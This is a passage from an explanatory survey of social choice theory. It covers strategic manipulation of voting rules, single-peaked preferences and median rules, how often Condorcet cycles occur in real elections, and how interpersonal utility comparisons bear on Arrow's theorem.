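A more useful rule might pick the Condorcet winner if there is one and declare a tie among all the options otherwise. Suppose Condorcet's first two voters rank A, B, C and B, C, A, and the third voter's true ranking is C, B, A. B is then the Condorcet winner. If voter 3 reports C, A, B, the majority cycle returns and all three options tie. An optimist would welcome the chance of getting C, while a pessimist would worry about A. Duggan and Schwartz count this as manipulation because a voter who prefers C to B strongly enough would take the gamble, whatever chance they give C. They also note that, with three voters and three options, this rule would pass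 a more lenient test that counts a lie only if it benefits the voter who tells it however the tie is resolved.

Most groups need one winner in the end. Conitzer and Walsh point out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again if a group breaks ties by a fixed order, and that its counterpart for lotteries applies if the group chooses among the winners at random.

### How hard is it to find a profitable lie?

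The theorem shows that a voter can gain by lying in at least one profile. That profile may be rare, and the voter may not recognize it. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a rule might be safe in practice if working out how to manipulate it takes too much computation.

They considered a voter who knows everyone else's ballots and wants a particular option to win. For many rules, a simple procedure finds a suitable ballot whenever one exists. The voter puts the desired option first, then fills each remaining place with any option that can go there without winning. In the Borda example, voter 1 puts A first. C can go second, but B can't, because it would then have 11 points to A's 10. B can't go third either, because it would tie with A, so D goes third and B last. This is the false ballot that elected A. With ten options there are more than 3.6 million possible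 ballots, but the procedure needs at most 45 checks.

Other rules are harder to manipulate. Under *instant runoff*, the option with the fewest first places drops out and its ballots pass to the next choice on each, until one option has a majority. Suppose four voters rank A, B, C, three rank B, C, A, and four rank C, B, A. B drops out first and C beats A by seven votes to four. If one of A's supporters ranks B first instead, A drops out and B beats C by seven to four, which that voter prefers. With many options, a manipulator has to consider many possible orders of elimination. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that finding a successful manipulation is *NP-hard*. On the standard assumption that P does not equal NP, no method can solve every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the election's size.

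This protection is weaker than it sounds. Conitzer and Walsh stress that NP-hardness describes the worst cases and requires the number of options to grow without limit. With six options, a voter can try all 720 ballots. Walsh found that even with hundreds of options, an existing algorithm could often quickly work out how to manipulate an instant-runoff election. Under Borda, coordinating two manipulators optimally is NP-hard, but a simple method succeeds with at most one manipulator more than the minimum.

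There is also a limit on how rare opportunities to manipulate can be. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz proved in 2012 that if a rule for three or more options is not close to one of the few non-manipulable rules, the share of profiles open to manipulation shrinks no faster than polynomially as voters and options are added. That share can still be small, and real preferences are not spread evenly over all possible profiles. For a large class of rules, and under some assumptions about how votes are distributed, Lirong Xia and Conitzer found that a coalition's power to manipulate depends on whether its size is above or below a threshold near the square root of the number of voters. In an electorate of a million, a coalition much smaller than a thousand can almost never change the result, while a much larger one almost always can.

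### Evidence from elections and experiments

Supporters of instant runoff often argue that it makes strategic voting impractical. *The probability of casting a pivotal vote* compares instant runoff with plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins. In its simulations, the chance of casting a decisive vote was similar under both systems, which suggests similar opportunities for strategic voting. However, a decisive vote may also be an honest one, so the chance of casting one is only part of the incentive to vote strategically. Eggers and Nowacki compare the incentives themselves in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*. They allow for uncertainty about the result and for strategic voting by others, two factors that are commonly left out.

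Complexity may also change how people vote without making them vote honestly. In a laboratory experiment on instant runoff, Dellis and Kröger (2024) found that complexity did hinder strategic voting, but participants tended to fall back on a rule of thumb rather than report their true preferences. A group that chooses a complicated voting rule to get honest ballots may therefore get ballots based on a rule of thumb instead.

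In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) measured how hard manipulation is by training over 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to manipulate eight voting methods. The simulated elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities and one of six kinds of limited information about the election, such as how many first places each candidate had, which candidate in each pair a majority preferred, or only who would win if everyone voted honestly. The network then chose that voter's ballot, while all the other voters voted honestly. The researchers measured the average gain over an honest vote, as a share of the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates, and compared it with the gain of an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot.

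In two of the three models used to generate preferences, sufficiently large networks learned to manipulate all eight methods profitably from the majority comparisons alone. The size of the gain varied a great deal. Borda was highly vulnerable, and smaller networks could learn to exploit it. Under instant runoff, an ideal manipulator could gain substantially, but networks with limited information gained much less. Those that knew only who would win an honest vote achieved between 30% and 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain.

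The most resistant methods overall were *Minimax*, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and *Split Cycle*, which removes the weakest majority victories from each cycle and elects whoever is then undefeated. In simulations where voters and candidates had positions on a two-dimensional map and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks could not profitably manipulate either method.

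These results give some support to McLean's view of Borda, but they do not show that IIA makes the difference. Minimax also violates IIA, because it compares two candidates partly by how each does against the rest. NP-hardness did not reliably predict which rules the networks could manipulate either. Nanson's method, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate, yet the networks learned to manipulate it profitably in the same two models in which they could manipulate all the other rules.

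The experiment covers only small elections with a single strategic voter. Holliday and colleagues leave open what would happen if everyone voted strategically, and whether the group would be better or worse off.

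## What becomes possible when preferences have a common structure?

Both theorems depend on profiles, or combinations of rankings, that may never arise in a given group. If people judge the options by a shared feature, such as cost, some profiles will not arise, and the group needs only a rule that works for the rest. Economists call this approach *domain restriction*. It gives up Arrow's unrestricted domain in an attempt to keep his other conditions.

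### The median voter

Duncan Black published the best-known case in 1948. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with three bears who must agree on the temperature of a shared pot of porridge:

- Papa: hot, warm, cold
- Mama: cold, warm, hot
- Baby: warm, hot, cold

The bears disagree about what is best, but their preferences all fit the line cold–warm–hot. Each bear has a best point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Preferences with this pattern are called *single-peaked*. The pattern does not restrict how someone compares options on opposite sides of their best point, so Baby could instead have put cold second.

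Of the six ways to rank three options without ties, four fit this line. The other two rank warm, the middle option, last. Condorcet's three voters don't fit any line, because whichever option goes in the middle is one voter's last choice.

Black proved that if an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, majority voting produces a ranking. Suppose there are no ties in anyone's preferences. When everybody's best points are lined up from left to right, the middle one, m, belongs to the *median voter*. Everyone whose best point is m or further right prefers m to any option on its left, because moving left from m takes them further from what they want. These people, who include the median voter, are a majority. The same argument works for options to the right, so m is the Condorcet winner.

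To find the rest of the ranking, we put m first and delete it from the line. Everyone's preferences over the remaining options are still single-peaked, so by the same argument, one of them beats all the others. That option goes second, and we repeat the step until none are left. Each option beats everything below it, so there are no cycles. The bears' ranking is warm, hot, cold.

Majority voting also satisfies weak Pareto and IIA here, and it has no dictator as long as nobody is the median voter in every profile that can arise. Arrow's proof doesn't apply because the step that shrinks a decisive coalition needs Condorcet's pattern of rankings, which can't occur when all the rankings fit a single line. With an even number of people, ties can still make the result intransitive, but the group can prevent this by adding one fixed ballot that fits the same line.

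### Why exaggeration does not help

Suppose three committee members are setting a budget between 0 and 100, and their preferred amounts are 10, 40 and 90. If the budget is the average of the amounts they ask for, honest requests give about 47. The member who wants 90 can raise this to 50 by asking for 100, or the member who wants 40 can bring it down to exactly 40 by asking for 20.

If they choose the median instead, the result is 40. The member who wants 90 gains nothing by asking for 100, because the median is still 40, and asking for less than 40 would lower the result. The same holds in reverse for the member who wants 10, and the member who wants 40 already gets it. The median rule is therefore strategyproof for single-peaked preferences, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply because the rule only has to handle those preferences.

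When preferences are not single-peaked, the median rule can reward a false vote. Suppose three voters are choosing how much a town should spend on a bridge that costs 100. One of them thinks half a bridge is worse than a whole one or none, so she would most like to spend 0, then 100, then 50. If the others vote for 50 and 100, her honest vote for 0 makes the median 50, her worst outcome. If she votes for 100 instead, the median is 100, which she prefers to 50.

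### Phantom voters

The median is one of a family of strategyproof rules that the economist Hervé Moulin described in 1980. These rules add *phantom voters*, whose votes are fixed, to the real ones and take the median of all the votes. If the real best points are 10, 40 and 90 and the phantoms are at 20 and 30, the five votes in order are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90, so the result is 30. As before, nobody can gain by exaggerating. The members who want 40 and 90 would like a higher result, but their votes are already above 30, so raising them further would not change the median.

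The phantoms determine the result when members disagree as much as possible. With phantoms at 20 and 30, the result is 20 if two members ask for 0 and one asks for 100, and 30 if one asks for 0 and two ask for 100. Moving both phantoms to 0 gives the lowest real vote, moving both to 100 gives the highest, and placing one at 0 and the other at 100 gives the ordinary median. Since there are only two phantoms and three real votes, the result never falls outside the range of the members' votes.

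Moulin also proved a converse for the case where voters can have any single-peaked preferences. If a strategyproof rule uses only voters' best points, treats voters equally and never picks an option when everyone prefers another, it must pick the median of the real votes and a fixed set of phantoms, with one fewer phantom than there are voters.

Supermajority rule is a familiar special case. *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2013) shows how phantom voters set the number of real votes a reform needs to replace the status quo. With nine real voters, there are eight phantoms. If three phantoms support the reform and five support the status quo, the reform needs six real votes to reach a majority of the seventeen.

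These rules don't take into account how strongly people feel. The committee's result would be the same if the member who wants 90 were desperate and the other two barely cared. Gershkov and colleagues asked whether another rule could do better without using payments or chance. In their model, where each person's utility from an option depends linearly on a single private number, any strategyproof rule that always chooses a Pareto-efficient option is still a median with phantoms. A planner can place the phantoms using advance knowledge of how preferences are likely to vary, and under standard assumptions the best placement comes close to maximizing total utility when the group is large. But the planner has to place them before anyone votes, so their positions can't depend on how strongly a particular member feels.

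### How much structure does majority rule need?

Single-peakedness is stricter than necessary. In 1966 Sen proposed a wider condition, *value restriction*. Among any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences qualify because nobody ranks the option that lies between the other two last. If towns along a road are choosing where to put a rubbish dump and each wants it as far away as possible, nobody ranks the middle site first. The condition also holds when everyone ranks a divisive candidate either first or last.

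To see why this prevents cycles, suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any two majorities share at least one member, so someone prefers A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks the options A, B, C. By the same reasoning, another person ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each option is then first for one of these people, middle for another and last for the third, which value restriction rules out.

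Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik showed in 1969 that, if people's rankings have no ties, no limit on the allowed rankings weaker than value restriction rules out majority cycles. If the allowed rankings violate value restriction, they include all three rankings of a Condorcet cycle, and three voters could hold one each. When ties are possible, their full condition also allows two other patterns.

In 2008, Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin used domain restriction to compare majority rule with other voting rules. They asked on which sets of rankings a rule gives coherent results (apart from rare ties), satisfies the Pareto condition and IIA, and treats all voters and all options equally. They found that majority rule meets these conditions on every set of rankings where any other rule does. And if another rule ever disagrees with majority rule on a set where majority rule meets the conditions, there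 is some set on which majority rule meets them and the other rule does not.

Borda's points system can violate IIA even when preferences are single-peaked, as it did in the earlier five-voter election, where all the rankings fit the line A–B–C. Majority rule never violates IIA. Dasgupta and Maskin's result is a good argument for majority rule when preferences have enough structure, but it helps less on an unrestricted domain, where every rule fails at least one of the conditions.

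### Cakes and budgets

Knowing a lot about people's preferences does not always help. Suppose three people are dividing a cake and each cares only about their own share. Consider three divisions, with shares in percent:

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Z | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Persons 2 and 3 prefer Y to X, persons 1 and 3 prefer Z to Y, and persons 1 and 2 prefer X to Z. Other divisions also lose a majority vote to some alternative, because two people can always gain by taking the third person's share and splitting it. Even an equal division loses to one that gives two people half each. Majority voting therefore has no winner, even though we know everyone's preferences exactly.

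Arrow's impossibility can return when there are several goods. Suppose Ann may get ten apples and two oranges, four of each, or two apples and ten oranges. Even if she is selfish and always wants more fruit, she could rank these three bundles in any order. Le Breton and Weymark survey many economic settings in which preferences can still vary enough in this way for Arrow's conditions to conflict.

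When policies have two dimensions, every option can also lose a majority vote to some other. Suppose three voters are choosing how much to spend on health and on schools. Their ideal budgets, with health first, are (20, 20), (30, 20) and (20, 30), and each prefers budgets closer to their own ideal. If the current budget is not on the line through two voters' ideals, moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both ideals, so those two voters will outvote the third. The three ideals form a triangle, so no budget lies on all three lines, and every budget therefore loses to some other.

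A few votes can take the group a long way. Starting from (23, 23), each of these proposals wins two votes to one:

- Voters 2 and 3 choose (26, 26).
- Voters 1 and 2 replace it with (26, 15).
- Voters 2 and 3 replace that with (34, 23).
- Voters 1 and 3 replace that with (7, 23).

All three voters like the final budget less than the one they started with.

Charles Plott showed in 1967 how special the exceptions are. Roughly, a policy can be safe from defeat only if each voter who wants to move it in one direction has a counterpart who wants to move it in exactly the opposite direction. A small change in one voter's preferences can destroy this balance. Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that when every policy can be defeated, a sequence of majority votes can generally lead from any policy to any other. Whoever controls the order of proposals could then, in principle, get almost any result.

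A committee can limit this by voting on one dimension at a time. The median is 20 for both health and schools, so the result is (20, 20). But voters 2 and 3 both prefer (25, 25), and the result is stable only because the procedure stops them from proposing (25, 25).

### How often do majorities cycle?

In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined ranked ballots from 1,936 elections and found only 16 without a Condorcet winner. There were 2 among 538 elections in the United States, 14 among 1,070 in Scotland and none among 328 in Australia. The Scottish elections had seven candidates on average. If every ranking were equally likely, about 37% of large elections with seven candidates would have no Condorcet winner.

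The two American exceptions were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with about 10,000 voters, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah head to head by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, the smallest of the three margins was 46 votes.

Cycles are rarer in some elections than in others. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from an online voting service and found no Condorcet winner in 26% of them. Many of these polls had few voters, which makes ties more likely, and a tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even if there is no cycle. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found a Condorcet winner in 83% of its nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes and 98.8% of those with at least 300. The subject matters too. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing,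 and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a Condorcet winner in 86% of a mixed collection of elections, but in only 37% of those built from rankings of cities.

Few countries use ranked ballots in national elections, so Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. The 424,413 respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair. Only Peru's 2011 presidential election had no Condorcet winner, and its cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Of all 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five had cycles.

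These preferences were not strictly single-peaked. Barbaro and Kurella note that nearly every possible ranking tends to appear in a large sample. To avoid a cycle, it is enough that few people rank the ideologically middle option last. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. A cycle would have needed either a GroenLinks majority over D66 or a reversal of both these results. Barbaro and Kurella show that only voters who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last could push both results toward reversal. Only 50 of the 938 respondents had that ranking.

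This seems hard to reconcile with McKelvey's theorem, especially since Barbaro and Kurella found that respondents' ratings usually reflected two or three underlying dimensions. The likely explanation is that the theorem covers every possible policy, while an election offers only a handful of parties. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about a legislature whose members can keep proposing amendments.

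A Condorcet winner can also exist and still lose. In Alaska's 2022 special congressional election, Nick Begich would have beaten either rival head to head, but instant runoff eliminated him first because he had the fewest first-choice votes.

### Does discussion create structure?

If shared structure prevents cycles, a group might try to create it by talking. People who discuss an energy plan may still disagree about the best choice but come to see all the options as trade-offs between cost and pollution. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea with data from nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. On each of thirteen issues, between 132 and 343 participants ranked three to five options before and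 after the event.

List and colleagues measured structure as the largest share of participants that any single line fitted. Across the thirteen issues, this share rose from an average of 51% to 61%. The largest increase, from 52% to 80%, came in New Haven, Connecticut, on whether nearby towns should share property-tax revenue. On the three issues that had already received the most public attention, including whether Australia should become a republic, the average did not rise.

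On average, participants' first choices became slightly more divided, so they did not simply come to agree. The share whose rankings fitted a common line rose by 15 percentage points among those who knew more about the issue at the end, compared with 5 points among those who knew less, which suggests that learning played a part. An experiment within the New Haven event also supports a causal effect of discussion. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and the other half second, and in each group most or all of the increase came around the time of that discussion.

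However, the data do not show that discussion removed any cycles. All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner before the participants met, even one on which the best line fitted only 24% of them. The discussions changed the Condorcet winner on eight of the thirteen issues.

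## Does it help to measure and compare people's utilities?

Restricting the domain helps only when people's preferences happen to share a structure. In 1970 Sen took another way around Arrow's theorem by keeping every profile but giving the rule more information about each person. He studied rules that combine people's utility functions, which assign a number to every option, into a group ranking. He called such a rule a *social welfare functional*.

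Suppose person 1 has a utility of 10 from option x and 6 from option y, while person 2 has 2 from x and 5 from y. The total is 12 for x and 11 for y, so a rule that adds up utilities ranks x higher. But if we measure person 2's utility in units half the size, person 2 has 4 from x and 10 from y, and the totals become 14 and 16. The rule now ranks y higher, although nothing about either person has changed.

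Sen handled this problem with *invariance conditions*. An invariance condition specifies which changes to the numbers leave their meaning the same, and requires the rule to give the same group ranking after any such change. If each person's unit is arbitrary, adding up utilities violates the condition.

### Why intensity alone does not help

Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains even if a rule uses cardinal utilities, which show the relative sizes of each person's own gains and losses, but has no way to compare utilities between people.

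The reason is IIA, which for social welfare functionals requires the group's ranking of x and y to depend only on people's utilities in x and y. This is weaker than Arrow's version, because it lets the rule use the numbers as well as their order. But when a scale's unit and zero are arbitrary, we can tell only which of two numbers on it is larger. For example, we can turn person 1's 10 and 6 into 1 and 0 by subtracting 6 and dividing by 4, or into 1,000 and 0 by subtracting 6 and multiplying by 250. We can turn any pair of unequal numbers into any other pair in the same order this way.

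We can also change the zero point and unit of each person's utilities separately. So x = (10, 2) and y = (6, 5) have the same meaning as x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), or x = (1,000, 0) and y = (0, 1). The invariance condition requires the same ranking of x and y in all these cases, and IIA stops the rule from using a third option, z, to tell the cases apart. The rule can then use only the fact that person 1 prefers x and person 2 prefers y. In *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments* (2004), Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton state the general result, which they credit to Sen, that a rule meeting both conditions uses only rankings. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to it.

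A group could instead drop IIA and let z affect how it ranks x and y. *Relative utilitarianism* rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds them up. If z = (0, 0), x gets 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and y gets 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so y ranks above x. If person 2's utility in z is 12 instead, x gets 1 + 0 = 1 and y gets 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so x ranks above y. The ranking of x and y reverses only because person 2 has a higher utility in z.

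Many social choice theorists treat dropping IIA as an alternative to making interpersonal comparisons. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) argues that the two approaches are more alike than they seem. Relative utilitarianism compares how much of each person's utility range lies between two options, and the Borda count compares how many options each person ranks below a given one. Dropping IIA helps because it allows such comparisons.

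These comparisons may not be fair, because relative utilitarianism gives everyone's favourite option the same score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one person who is content with cheap food and another whom only caviar satisfies. It is not obvious that we should count them as equally well off when each gets what they want.

### What each kind of comparison allows

If a group keeps IIA, it needs more comparisons between utilities to be meaningful. For example, utility *levels* could be comparable, so that we can tell whether person 2 is worse off in x than person 1 is in y. This is enough to use *leximin*, which prefers the option whose worst-off person is better off. It breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off people, and so on. Leximin ranks y above x because the lowest utility is 5 in y and 2 in x. It is related to John Rawls's difference principle, although Rawls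 compared people's resources rather than their utilities. In the earlier example of dividing a cake, majority voting had no winner, but leximin chooses the equal division if everyone gets the same utility from the same share.

Alternatively, we may be able to compare *differences* in utility, weighing person 1's gain of 4 from choosing x against person 2's loss of 3. This is enough to add up utilities, even if we can't tell who is better off. The table shows which rules each kind of information allows if the group keeps Arrow's other conditions.

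| Meaningful information | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Example of a rule | Higher-ranked option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's order only | Any order-preserving change, separately for each person | None | – |
| Cardinal utility, not comparable | A new unit and zero, separately for each person | None | – |
| Positive utility with a natural zero, units not comparable | A new unit, separately for each person | Product of utilities | y |
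| Comparable levels | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Leximin | y |
| Comparable differences | The same new unit for everyone, separate new zeros | Sum of utilities | x |
| Comparable levels and differences | The same new unit and zero for everyone | Leximin or sum | y or x |
| Comparable levels and differences, natural zero | The same new unit for everyone | Sum of square roots (if no utility is negative) | y |

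We can check some of these entries with the same two options. If we add 10 to person 2's utilities, x becomes (10, 12) and y becomes (6, 15). Leximin now ranks x above y, so it is unsuitable when each person's zero is arbitrary. The sum is still one point higher for x. If we instead replace every utility with its square root, leximin still ranks y above x, but the sum is now higher for y, at about 4.69 compared with 4.58 for x.

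The product of utilities, often called the *Nash product* after the mathematician John Nash, is 20 for x and 30 for y. Measuring person 2's utility in units half as large doubles both products and leaves the ranking unchanged. Using the product still involves comparing people, because, as Baccelli points out, a natural zero makes ratios comparable even if units are not. Moving from y to x raises person 1's utility by 67% and lowers person 2's by 60%, whatever units are used.

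The product depends on choosing the right zero for each person's utility. In Nash's theory of bargaining, the zero is what each person gets if they fail to agree, but many social decisions have no such natural starting point. Utilities must also be positive. If two people each get −2 from one option and −1 from another, the products are 4 and 1, so the rule prefers the option that is worse for both.

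Adding the square roots of people's utilities gives extra weight to gains by people who are badly off, in line with the philosophical view called *prioritarianism*. This rule also needs a natural zero. In the original example it ranks y above x, but if we add 10 to everybody's utilities, the scores become about 7.94 for x and 7.87 for y, so x ranks higher.

### From information to a single rule

If differences in utility can be compared between people, a group can rank options by adding up utilities, and under a few other conditions it must. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved this in 1977. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) gives a slightly stronger version. It starts from the condition that a group should rank two options equally if everyone has the same utility in both. Together with IIA and an unrestricted domain, this means that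 the rule can use only people's utilities and must ignore everything else about the options, including any rights they violate.

The rule must also satisfy weak Pareto and treat people equally, so that swapping two people's utilities makes no difference. It must give the same ranking if we add the same constant to one person's utility for every option, because utility levels are not comparable between people. Ranking options by the sum of utilities is the only rule that meets all these conditions.

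The proof is short for two people. The option v = (6.5, 5.5) has the same total as x = (10, 2). Subtracting 6.5 from person 1's utilities and 2 from person 2's must not affect the ranking, and it gives x = (3.5, 0) and v = (0, 3.5). These differ only in which person has which utility, so the group must rank x and v equally. But v is better for both people than y = (6, 5), so by weak Pareto v ranks above y, and therefore x does too. The same steps work for any two options with different totals, and repeating them extends the result to larger groups.

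This is a weaker argument for utilitarianism than it may seem. The subtraction removes the information that person 2 is worse off than person 1 in both options. If we can't compare utility levels, we couldn't have used that information anyway. But if we can, the proof gives no reason to ignore it. Sen's objection to utilitarianism shows why levels matter. Suppose a disability means that someone gets less utility than others from any given income. To maximize total utility, a society would give that person a *smaller* share of income, although they would already be worse off with an equal share.

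Peter Hammond's 1976 characterization of leximin uses an equity condition that protects the worse-off. It applies when two people disagree about two options, everyone else is as well off under one option as under the other, and one of the two people is worse off than the other whichever option the group chooses. In that case, the group must not rank the options against the worse-off person's wishes. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with an unrestricted domain, IIA, equal treatment of people and the strong Pareto condition, which counts a change as an improvement if it helps someone and hurts nobody.

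In the example, person 2 is worse off in both options. By the equity condition, (5.5, 4.5) is at least as good as x = (10, 2), and y = (6, 5) is better for both people than (5.5, 4.5), so y ranks above x. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the gains and losses. With three people, the condition lets us move from (2, 10, 10) to (2.05, 5, 10) and then to (2.1, 5, 5), so two people lose half their utility to give the third a gain of 0.1. With a million people, a tiny gain for one could outweigh large losses for all the others by the same reasoning. Someone who likes the equity condition in a conflict between two people may find this consequence hard to accept.

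When both levels and differences are comparable, there is still little room for a compromise between the two rules, as Robert Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978. They assumed strong Pareto, equal treatment and a minimal equity condition under which the better-off person does not always get their way. They also assumed *separability*, which requires the group to ignore the utility levels of anyone who is equally well off in both options. With three or more people, the rule must then either be leximin or rank options by total utility whenever the totals differ.

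Someone who cares about inequality might reject the separability condition. For two people, a compromise rule could count the worse-off person's utility three times and the better-off person's once, which gives 16 for x and 21 for y. For three people, the weights could be 5, 3 and 1, starting with the worst off. Such a rule gives the worst off some priority without letting a tiny gain for them outweigh a loss of any size to others. But it violates separability, because the weight on a person's utility depends on how many others are better off, including people the decision does not affect.

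### How exact must comparisons be?

Robbins and Jevons doubted that anyone could find an exact rate for converting one person's satisfaction into another's. Sen replied that a group may not need one. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost in total, even if we can't put everyone's utilities on one precise scale. Suppose 100,000 people each lost 1 unit on their own scales and Nero gained 10 on his. The fire would have increased total utility only if one of Nero's units were worth more than 10,000 of theirs.

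Sen called this *partial comparability*. We consider a range of exchange rates that seem reasonable, rather than a single rate, and rank one option above another only if it has the higher total at every rate in the range. In the example with x and y, person 1 gains 4 from choosing x and person 2 loses 3. If person 2's unit is worth t of person 1's, x has the higher total whenever t is below 4/3. Someone who thinks t lies between 0.5 and 1.2 can therefore rank x above y. If the range is 0.5 to 2, neither option ranks above the other.

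A single exchange rate between people's utilities gives ordinary utilitarianism, while allowing every positive rate leaves little more than the Pareto comparison. A narrower range of rates settles more cases than allowing them all. The results never form a cycle, because if one option beats a second at every allowed rate, and the second beats a third at every allowed rate, then the first also beats the third. But a group that uses a range of rates gives up Arrow's requirement that it be able to rank every pair of options.

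This method still needs some basis for choosing the range. Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that we could hardly understand other people's feelings without comparing them with our own. That argument makes it hard to defend refusing all comparisons between people, but it doesn't determine how wide the range should be in cases less extreme than Nero's.

Voting will not supply the range either. Sen notes that ballots provide no direct comparisons of well-being and leave out people who do not vote. Asking voters to report their utilities would invite exaggeration, because Gibbard's theorem also applies to score ballots. Social welfare functionals are therefore better suited to an official or researcher judging policies from outside evidence than to an election.

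### Harsanyi's argument from risk

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum of utilities differently, from choices that involve chance. He used a measure of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed in the 1940s. Suppose Ann prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If we give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, B has a utility of 0.7. If Ann's preferences over gambles meet certain consistency conditions, the axioms of *expected utility theory*, she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

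Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out Harsanyi's three premises:

- Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The social ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- The social ranking respects strong Pareto, applied to lotteries. In particular, if two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good socially.

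Harsanyi concludes that the social ranking follows a weighted sum of individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. To see why, take two people and three options, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0, 0), where each pair lists the two people's utilities, and set society's utility for C at 0. Compare a fourth option, D = (0.5, 0.3), with a lottery that has a 50% chance of A, a 30% chance of B and a 20% chance of C. The lottery gives person 1 an average utility of 0.5 and person 2 an average utility of 0.3, the same as D. Both people are therefore indifferent between the two, so society must be too.

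Society's average utility from the lottery is 0.5 times its utility for A plus 0.3 times its utility for B. Its utility for D must therefore be the same sum, which weights the two people's utilities by society's utilities for A and B. Strong Pareto makes both weights positive. A similar argument covers other options.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine whose utility should count for more. It concerns a single profile, so the weights could differ in another. Even equal weights mean little unless we can compare one person's units of utility with another's. Karni and Weymark (2024) build on the theorem to characterize relative utilitarianism, which fixes the units by measuring everyone's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. Mongin (1994) restates the theorem for social welfare functionals, which cover many profiles at once, and argues that this answers at least one of Sen's objections. With many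 profiles and comparable utilities, Blackorby and colleagues derive an unweighted sum by also requiring that people be treated equally.

The second premise is also open to doubt. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that society might care about how it distributes chances. If two people need the same indivisible good equally, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. But if society is indifferent about who gets the good, expected utility theory requires society to be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the good to either person outright.

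Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, which applies even if all the premises are true. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures how people rank gambles, which may differ from how well their lives go. Suppose that each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare. They would then prefer a guaranteed welfare of 4 to an even chance of 9 or 0, which averages 4.5. Now let x = (10, 2) and y = (6, 5) stand for levels of *welfare*. A utilitarian chooses x because its total is higher. But the sum of the square roots is higher for y, so a society could satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises and choose y. On this view, Harsanyi's theorem is as compatible with prioritarianism as with utilitarianism.

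Greaves replies that the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup", because the objection assumes an exact scale of welfare that exists independently of gambles. In her view, early utilitarians had not settled what would make one gain in well-being exactly twice as large as another, so Harsanyi could use von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to make their theory precise without replacing some other quantity they had in mind.

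This reply seems convincing if all we can say about someone's welfare, apart from their attitude to risk, is that one life is better for them than another. It is less convincing to someone who thinks that, for instance, the intensity and duration of pleasure already provide a scale for welfare. The reply concerns measurement within one person's life, and Greaves deliberately sets aside the separate problem of comparing different people.

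### Grades instead of numbers

Voters can also provide more information than a ranking without reporting numerical utilities, by grading each option as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible. Arrow's framework excludes this information. He acknowledged this in a 2012 interview, saying that letting voters sort options into such classes "changes the nature of voting".

Suppose three voters grade two options as follows:

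| Voter | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Good |
| 2 | Acceptable | Excellent |
| 3 | Acceptable | Poor |

*Median grading* gives each option its middle grade, so A is acceptable and B is good, and B wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for an odd number of voters, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. As with total scores, the results can't form a cycle, and the comparison of two options depends only on their grades. No voter is a dictator, because if two of three voters give an option the same grade, that grade is the median whatever the third voter does.

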